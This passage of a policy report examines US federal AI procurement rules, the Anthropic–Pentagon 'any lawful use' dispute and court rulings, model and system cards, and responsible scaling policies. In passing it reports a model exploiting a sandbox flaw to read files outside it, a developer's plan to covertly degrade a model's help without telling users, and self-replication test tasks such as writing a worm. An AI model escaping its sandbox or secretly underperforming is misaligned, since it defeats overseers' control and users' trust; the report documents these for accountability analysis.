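The chain is weakest at the third step. The 200-person company uses the model under standard online terms that it cannot negotiate. It can promise the agency that the model complies, but it can't make the developer comply or easily check whether the developer has done so. If the promise is false, the company could be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each invoice. The developer controls the model but has no contract with the agency, so most of the legal risk falls on the company, even though it has less power than the developer to reduce that risk.

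At the fourth step, a developer has little reason to change its product for everyone if a separate government version is cheap. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the low-power Energy Star standard. Manufacturers soon met it on most of the machines they sold to the public, because it made little sense to build a second, less efficient line. AI developers can offer different versions more easily. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used a separate model called Claude Gov, with looser terms, since March 2025. When the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem for that agency.

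Purchasing conditions should spread documentation more easily than they spread changes in how models behave. A developer that has written a report for one customer can give it to everyone with almost no extra work.

### Federal guidance from 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration issued two memoranda on AI in federal agencies in 2024. The first, M-24-10, gave agencies until that December to assess and test systems that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using them. It also suggested that agencies ask vendors for model cards, data cards or system cards, which describe a model, its training data or a whole product. The second, M-24-18, told agencies to use their contracts to get the information they needed from vendors.

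In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's memos on using and buying AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18, but kept some of their requirements. M-25-21, on using AI, merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into "high-impact AI" and still required impact assessments, testing before use and human oversight. It dropped a separate duty to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination. M-25-22, on buying AI, told agencies to favour American products, avoid dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from training commercial models on government data without permission.

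In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". It set two principles for the language models that agencies buy: they should be truthful, and they should not favour an ideology. The budget office's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them. Under this memorandum, known as M-26-04, an agency seeking offers for a language model must request:

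- the acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

If it needs to, an agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agency should also make compliance a condition of payment, so it can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

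The first two items on the list began as developers' own practices, and the government then made them conditions of sale for companies. Their purpose also changed. Google researchers proposed model cards to show whether a model worked worse for some groups of people, a concern the Biden administration shared. The Trump administration wants the same kind of document to help it find ideological bias.

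M-26-04 demands less than it appears to. Agencies must ask for cards, but Vought acknowledged that few vendors produce all three kinds and that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to help. Agencies don't have to publish what they receive, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies can ask for more than the minimum. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells staff to complete an impact assessment before they seek offers, covering civil rights, privacy, bias testing and human oversight. The department's standard clause then requires the contractor to:

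- provide a use policy, a data card and an account of the system's known risks
- test for demographic as well as political bias
- give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety

A contractor that breaks these rules gets a chance to fix the problem before the department can withhold payment. The clause applies to subcontractors at every level, which should help with the third step of the chain. But a small contractor still needs the developer to agree to the clause, and the department has so far excluded the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

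### Anthropic's two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some work that its public policy did not, including offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human making the decision.

These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

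That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept.

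Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

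The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, because it excluded Anthropic only from work on national security systems. Congress created the power to make such designations in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military technology, and Baker Botts notes that the Pentagon had never before used it against an American company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, the official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

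The effects extended beyond defence. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A buyer can therefore put much more of a supplier's revenue at risk than it spends itself, because other customers worry about their own contracts.

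### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The government had also given Anthropic no warning or chance to respond, a failure of due process much like the one the Houston teachers complained of. She held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the record contained no explanation of why milder measures would not have worked.

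Much of the case depended on how Claude works. The Pentagon's original memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not access a model after delivering it, and the government offered no evidence that it could. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. A short hearing before the designation might have corrected the memorandum's mistake.

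The Washington case concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, and it had the opposite result. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

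On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded his powers under the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

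Anthropic had therefore defeated the government-wide ban and the ban on unrelated business, though Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal. The Washington ruling still allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

Contractors may go further than the ruling requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Dropping them may be easier than proving that no employee used Claude on a military project. An exclusion can pass down the supply chain more easily than a duty, because a small company that can't make a developer hand over test results can still stop using its model.

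### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company had proposed that the military call it in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during a battle.

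Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more moderate version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to the military depending on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with it.

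Anthropic agreed that the military, not companies, makes military decisions. It defended its restrictions mainly as a manufacturer's judgement that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. American agencies can, for example, buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed accounts of people's lives. On this view, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection where the law is out of date.

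The two sides disagreed more about whether the government could penalise a company for refusing its terms than about the Pentagon's right to use another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Lin said it could choose any vendor it liked.

The government answered that it no longer trusted Anthropic and could not fully inspect a model. At a May hearing, Katsas and the third judge, Neomi Rao, suggested that this might be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so the difficulty of inspecting a model can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed a deal with OpenAI. The decision rested on trust, and Lin concluded that the loss of trust came mainly from Anthropic's public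 criticism.

Neither arrangement makes the Pentagon fully accountable. With its restrictions in place, Anthropic could have objected or ended the contract, but it could not have seen how the military used Claude, so it would have been a weak forum in Bovens's sense. Voters did not choose its managers, either. Congress and the courts have much stronger powers, but a court can only enforce the law as it stands. It would be better for Congress to write the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would also spare the military from negotiating them with each supplier.

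### The draft clause for other agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use. On 6 March 2026, in the same week as the designation, it published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

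This would have subjected suppliers across the government to much the same demand that Anthropic had refused. It also fitted awkwardly with M-26-04, which required agencies to request a developer's acceptable use policy, because agencies would not have had to follow the policy they received. Baker Botts pointed out another conflict, since the draft required truthful answers but some models refuse questions because they can't answer them reliably.

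The requirements had some limits. Developers would not have had to retrain their models, and an agency could agree to change the licence for a particular order. When the government asked for system cards or similar documents, a contractor had to supply only those that already existed.

Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower draft in June. Crowell &amp; Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two:

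| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract, using commercially available features |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Allowed in part, but contractors must maximise their use of American models |
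| Companies further down the chain | The contractor is responsible for their compliance | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |
| Contract ended for breaking the neutrality rules | Contractor pays reasonable shutdown costs | Contractor pays, up to a cap, only if it failed to fix the problem after written notice |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets |

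The change to the licence matters most because an agency that buys the features a developer sells commercially would probably get the developer's ordinary restrictions with them. The June draft would not settle the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy is separate.

The June draft also tries to fix the third step of the chain by giving developers their own obligations. The contractor would still have to get the developer to accept them, and Crowell & Moring advises contractors to check whether their existing agreements allow this. The 200-person company would have a clearer document to send its developer, but no more power to make the developer sign it. GSA accepted comments on the draft until early August 2026, when the clause was still a proposal.

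## Model cards: a company research proposal that became a general expectation

The model cards that American agencies now request from AI suppliers started in a company's research group. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page document with each trained model, explaining what the model is for and how well it works for different people. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. They presented the paper in January 2019 at FAT*, an academic conference that grew out of the FAT/ML workshops.

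Model cards are therefore an exception to the pattern of governments adopting a practice and companies following. Mitchell and colleagues were mostly responding to failures in commercial products, and companies were early users of the format. Government had some influence, although the format did not come from an agency. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by categories such as age, race and gender. They also thought cards would suit proposed checks on software for government benefits, employment evaluations and criminal risk scores, so they knew of the debate about public-sector algorithms.

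### What a card contains

The paper suggested nine sections:

1. **Model details:** who made the model, when, and which version it is
2. **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses the model is unsuitable for
3. **Factors:** groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance
4. **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and why
5. **Evaluation data:** what the developer tested the model on
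6. **Training data:** what the model learned from
7. **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor, and for combinations of factors
8. **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harm and steps to reduce it
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to report results for combinations of groups because results for single groups can hide discrimination. It cites Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers, so Black women had no chance of either job.

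One of the paper's two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photos. The card listed intended uses, such as cartoon effects and describing pictures to blind people, and included a warning against using the model to detect emotions. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups. The card had no results by skin type because the celebrity photos in the test set had no labels for it.

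### The audit and the datasheets behind the idea

That gap was awkward, because skin type was central to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit that did most to inspire the demand for results by group. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, wrote it with Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the model cards paper. They collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through three commercial products that guess a person's gender. Raji and Buolamwini later tested newer versions of the same products. The error rates were:

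| Product | Everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

A buyer who saw only IBM's overall figure would not have known that the product misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. The retest suggests that publishing the breakdown also pressured the companies to improve. Amazon's product, which the first audit did not cover, still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the retest.

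The idea of a standard document came partly from *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and six colleagues posted online in March 2018. Electronics manufacturers supply datasheets that describe how a component performs under different conditions. Gebru and her colleagues wanted dataset creators to provide similar documents explaining why they had collected the data, what it contained and which uses to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to accompany these datasheets.

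Kate Crawford co-wrote both the datasheets paper and AI Now's proposal for impact assessments in public agencies, which appeared a month later. A small professional network was therefore making demands of companies and governments at the same time, which makes it hard to treat either sector as the source of the other's practices.

### From a conference paper to system cards

Google published sample cards for two of its cloud products in November 2019. OpenAI also published a card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and credited Mitchell and colleagues for the idea. In July 2020, two Google engineers announced free software for producing cards (Fang and Miao, *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, 2020).

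People also carried the practice between organisations. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Mitchell then joined Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and worked on the model card template and guidebook it released in 2022. Hugging Face displays the card on a model's main page, so visitors can see when a developer hasn't written one.

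Teachers took up model cards too. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists lessons on them from Code.org, which provides computing courses for schools, and Kaggle, a site for data scientists. These lessons are an example of the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described.

Frontier developers later expanded the model card into the system card, a longer report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. In its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged both model cards and Meta's 2022 use of the term "system card" for an explanation of how Instagram ranks posts. These acknowledgements, the shared sections and the known staff moves make model cards one of the clearest cases of diffusion among AI accountability practices.

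### Intended use and results by group in 2026

Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two products use the same model with different safeguards. The document is more than 200 pages long, but *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an independent review, still calls it a "model card". Two of the original fields show how much the content has changed.

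A card's intended-use section was supposed to tell readers what a model was good for. In its GPT-2 card, for example, OpenAI warned that the model could not distinguish fact from fiction and so was unsuitable for uses that required the text to be true. Anthropic instead refers readers to its separate Usage Policy, which covers prohibited uses and conditions for high-risk ones. A benefits agency can learn from the policy whether Anthropic permits it to use Claude on claims, but it would have to judge how well Claude would do the job from test scores in the system card, which cover subjects such as healthcare, legal work and office tasks.

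The change makes sense because nobody could list every suitable use of a general-purpose model. Part of the original field survives in a stricter form. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to name a model's intended users, and Anthropic enforces a distinction between users by offering two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions.

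The practice of reporting results by group has survived less well. Anthropic tested for bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". A second version supplies the missing information. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those that supplied the information.

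Anthropic also reported a bias score, which is positive if the model's mistakes tend to follow stereotypes and negative if they tend to go against them. The scores were 0.03% for ambiguous questions and −0.91% for unambiguous ones. These are good results, but the bias section gives only overall figures. A score near zero could mean that the model has almost no bias, or that its biases cancel out, for example if it leans towards stereotypes about age and away from stereotypes about race.

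*Gender Shades* tested whether a product worked equally well for different people, whereas the benchmark tests whether a model makes prejudiced assumptions about people in a story. A chatbot could pass the benchmark and still give worse answers to people who write in a regional dialect. A test like the one in *Gender Shades* is harder to run on a chatbot, because the developer often doesn't know who the users are. But the developer could write the same questions in several dialects and compare the answers.

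Anthropic's section on training data is brief too. It mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and describes the company's web crawler. In the original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues accepted that training data might be secret, but asked developers in that case to reveal at least how it was distributed across groups.

Most of the 200 pages cover subjects that the 2018 paper did not mention. Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make weapons, break into computers or run deceptive political campaigns, and whether it would evade human oversight. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A separate 27-page chapter assesses the model's welfare.

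The system card therefore has a different purpose from the original model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether a model suited a particular job and was fair to those it affected, while frontier developers mainly want to show that a model is safe enough to release. Part of the work on system cards also helps Anthropic comply with laws in California and the EU. The company assesses some of the same dangers in separate Risk Reports.

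### How complete the documents are

*What's documented in AI?*, the largest study of ordinary model cards, analyzed 32,111 cards collected from Hugging Face in 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, while only 17% described limitations, 15% gave test results and 2% covered environmental impact. Developers were most likely to leave out information that could discourage people from using their models.

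In an experiment, the researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had a poor card or none, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. If that result holds more widely, developers have a self-interested reason to write cards, although the study did not show that better cards led people to use models more carefully. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also found a substantial gap between the original proposal and the cards developers wrote.

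For large companies, the best recent measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It covers more than model cards, scoring companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to how people use their products. For the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

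The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies revealed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and what effects that use had.

The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. It did not do so in 2025.

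Wan and colleagues found that companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. They were the five large companies in the sample that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. That is consistent with a norm that companies follow to protect their reputations, which gives them little reason to publish more than they need to look respectable.

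### Models released before their cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model's safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it included too little information about safety tests. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) lists Doshi in its acknowledgments.

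OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, Google's and OpenAI's explanations are evidence that the norm existed. Neither company denied that developers of powerful models should publish a report. But each decided for itself when the norm applied, using a word such as "experimental" or "frontier" that it could define as it liked. New York employers had similar freedom to decide whether the city's law on hiring software covered them.

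Companies documented some important releases more promptly in 2026. In the first week of September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and both published system cards that same week. When a card comes out with the model, though, outsiders still have no time to examine the card before people start using the model.

### Selective reporting, and what outsiders can check

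The obvious criticism of all these documents is that companies write them about their own products, choosing the tests and interpreting the results. In their original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading claims. They recommended using cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

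Anthropic's test of political influence campaigns shows the difficulty of having a company evaluate its own model. The company asked a version of Mythos 5.1 with less safety training to run campaigns on simulated social media, for example to discourage people from voting. The model's median score on that task was 29.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale and its targets were simulated people. Those reasons are reasonable, but Anthropic also defined the danger level, designed the test and judged the result.

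Comparing models is difficult too, although it was one of the original purposes of model cards. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that developers often test different things. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may use different versions or give their models different tools.

Defenders of the cards can reply that a flawed public statement is still more useful than silence, because people can argue with it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November system card chapter by chapter and sharply disputes part of its assessment of the model's autonomy. Outsiders can also compare a company's reports over time. On 9 September, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in every setting.

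Anthropic made a more striking correction in June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally disclosed that the company would make Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without letting users see when this happened. A reader quoted the passage in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion within an hour of the thread's appearance. Anthropic revised the card two days after publication. The updated text in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a safeguard that switches the user to an Opus model instead. The timing doesn't prove that readers caused the change, but without the card they would have had much less to object to.

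Companies also publish some unflattering results. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1, without the standing instructions it gets in the Claude app, responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model, and read files outside it. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left these results out, though readers still can't know what Anthropic omitted.

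The defence is therefore stronger for claims that outsiders can test. Once a model is public, researchers can ask it harmful questions and compare their results with the developer's. They can't check its training data, its behaviour inside the company or a version without safeguards unless the developer gives them access. Anthropic uses outside testers, including the evaluation organisation METR, but ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 itself.

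There is little direct evidence that writing a model card leads developers to build better models. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools for responsible AI, a category that includes documentation templates. Most examined whether people found a tool easy to use, and few examined whether it changed how they developed AI. Only three of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported using contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

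The evidence for outside audits is better, though still limited. After *Gender Shades*, all three companies sharply reduced the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru had exposed. The researchers chose the test and published the results without needing the companies' permission, whereas an AI developer decides which tests and results to include in its own system card.

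## Responsible scaling policies: how frontier developers copied one another

Besides system cards, which describe models they have already built, frontier developers publish promises about models they haven't built yet. These are often if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published the first full set in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable. By December 2025 eleven other companies had published frontier safety frameworks of their own.

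Some of the companies shared advisers and all of them faced pressure from governments, which could explain much of the resemblance between their frameworks, even though it looks like a clear case of copying.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels. It placed Claude 2, its latest model, at Level 2 and set out what it would do when a model reached Level 3. A model could reach Level 3 by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. It could also get there by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. The commitment about self-copying had four parts:

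1. The capability threshold was passing at least half of a set of tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours.
2. The test gave the model ten tries at each task, and one success counted as a pass.
3. The required safeguard was security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and that even a government could do so only at significant expense.
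4. The consequence, if the safeguard was not ready, was a pause in training.

Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including writing a simple computer worm that would spread to badly protected machines and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Training could continue if a model passed two of the tasks, but if it passed three, Anthropic would have to put the Level 3 security measures in place before training it further.

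If those measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could design a better test, but its board would have to approve the change to the policy before training resumed. Otherwise the pause would last until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

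A model might also become dangerous between tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that reflects both computing power and better methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model reached the warning level just after a test at 10 units of effective compute, Anthropic would test it again by 40 units, before it became dangerous at about 60.

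These numbers proved hard to apply. Anthropic disclosed in a review after the first year that it had run its latest tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one subject, it had not designed the tests to show the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version dropped the sixfold margin and allowed six months between tests. The margin had been one of the policy's most precise commitments and had lasted 13 months. The new version also turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing but would not automatically require Level 3 safeguards.

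### An outside adviser and laboratory safety

METR, then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano before Anthropic adopted it, and Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, recommended that a policy cover limits on dangerous capabilities, protections, evaluation, the response when protections fall short, and accountability. Accountability meant that outsiders should be able to check whether the developer kept its promises, and that the developer should not change the policy hastily or in secret.

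METR thought the conditional form would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who expected a catastrophe could support a policy that would stop development if tests found dangerous capabilities, and those who thought the worry premature could support it too, because development would continue if the tests found nothing. METR did not think voluntary promises would be enough, but it hoped they would let companies practise methods that governments could later require.

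Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. It noted that the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, whereas its own higher levels would cover systems that nobody had built. It therefore defined only Levels 2 and 3 in detail and promised to define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model. It also compared its policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before sale, and cited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. It consulted the researchers who wrote a study on protecting model weights for RAND, an American research institute.

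Neither METR's proposal nor the influences Anthropic named include algorithmic impact assessments. Like Anthropic's policy, Canada's assessment tool has levels with increasingly strict requirements, but biosafety levels, which Anthropic cited, explain that feature of its policy at least as well. Canada's levels also depend on what an agency wants to use a system for, while Anthropic's depended on what a model could do, regardless of who used it.

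On this evidence, responsible scaling policies drew partly on government rules about laboratories, but no document connects them to the campaigns over public-sector algorithms. They are clearly linked to model cards, since Anthropic's policy required one for every significant new model.

### Who adopted a framework, and when

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came next, on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to the version history on its *Frontier Safety* page.

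Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three that already had detailed ones. The rest had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs around the deadline. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025.

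Four more companies later joined the pledge, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

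### Imitation, shared advice or government pressure

Government pressure best explains when most companies published, since nine of the twelve did so after the Seoul pledge. It may also have affected the first three. British ministers were already urging developers in 2023 to adopt what they called responsible capability scaling, and Anthropic welcomed this in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

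Pressure explains less about why companies chose this design. Signatories of the Seoul pledge agreed to set thresholds and to plan what they would do if a model reached them. Three companies had already published such frameworks, so the pledge probably spread their design to other companies.

Some of the wording suggests direct copying. Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced its list of dangers with "Our current understanding suggests at least two general sources of catastrophic risk". Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, introduced its own with "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models of concern". Anthropic and OpenAI also define dangerous help with weapons in similar terms. Anthropic's definition refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's refers to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background".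 Such similarities are better evidence of imitation than a shared concern about biological weapons, which any careful developer might have.

The companies also had advisers in common. Magic tracks "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term METR used in its 2023 proposal. On its *Published company policies* page, METR offers developers help and example drafts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR word its proposal, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

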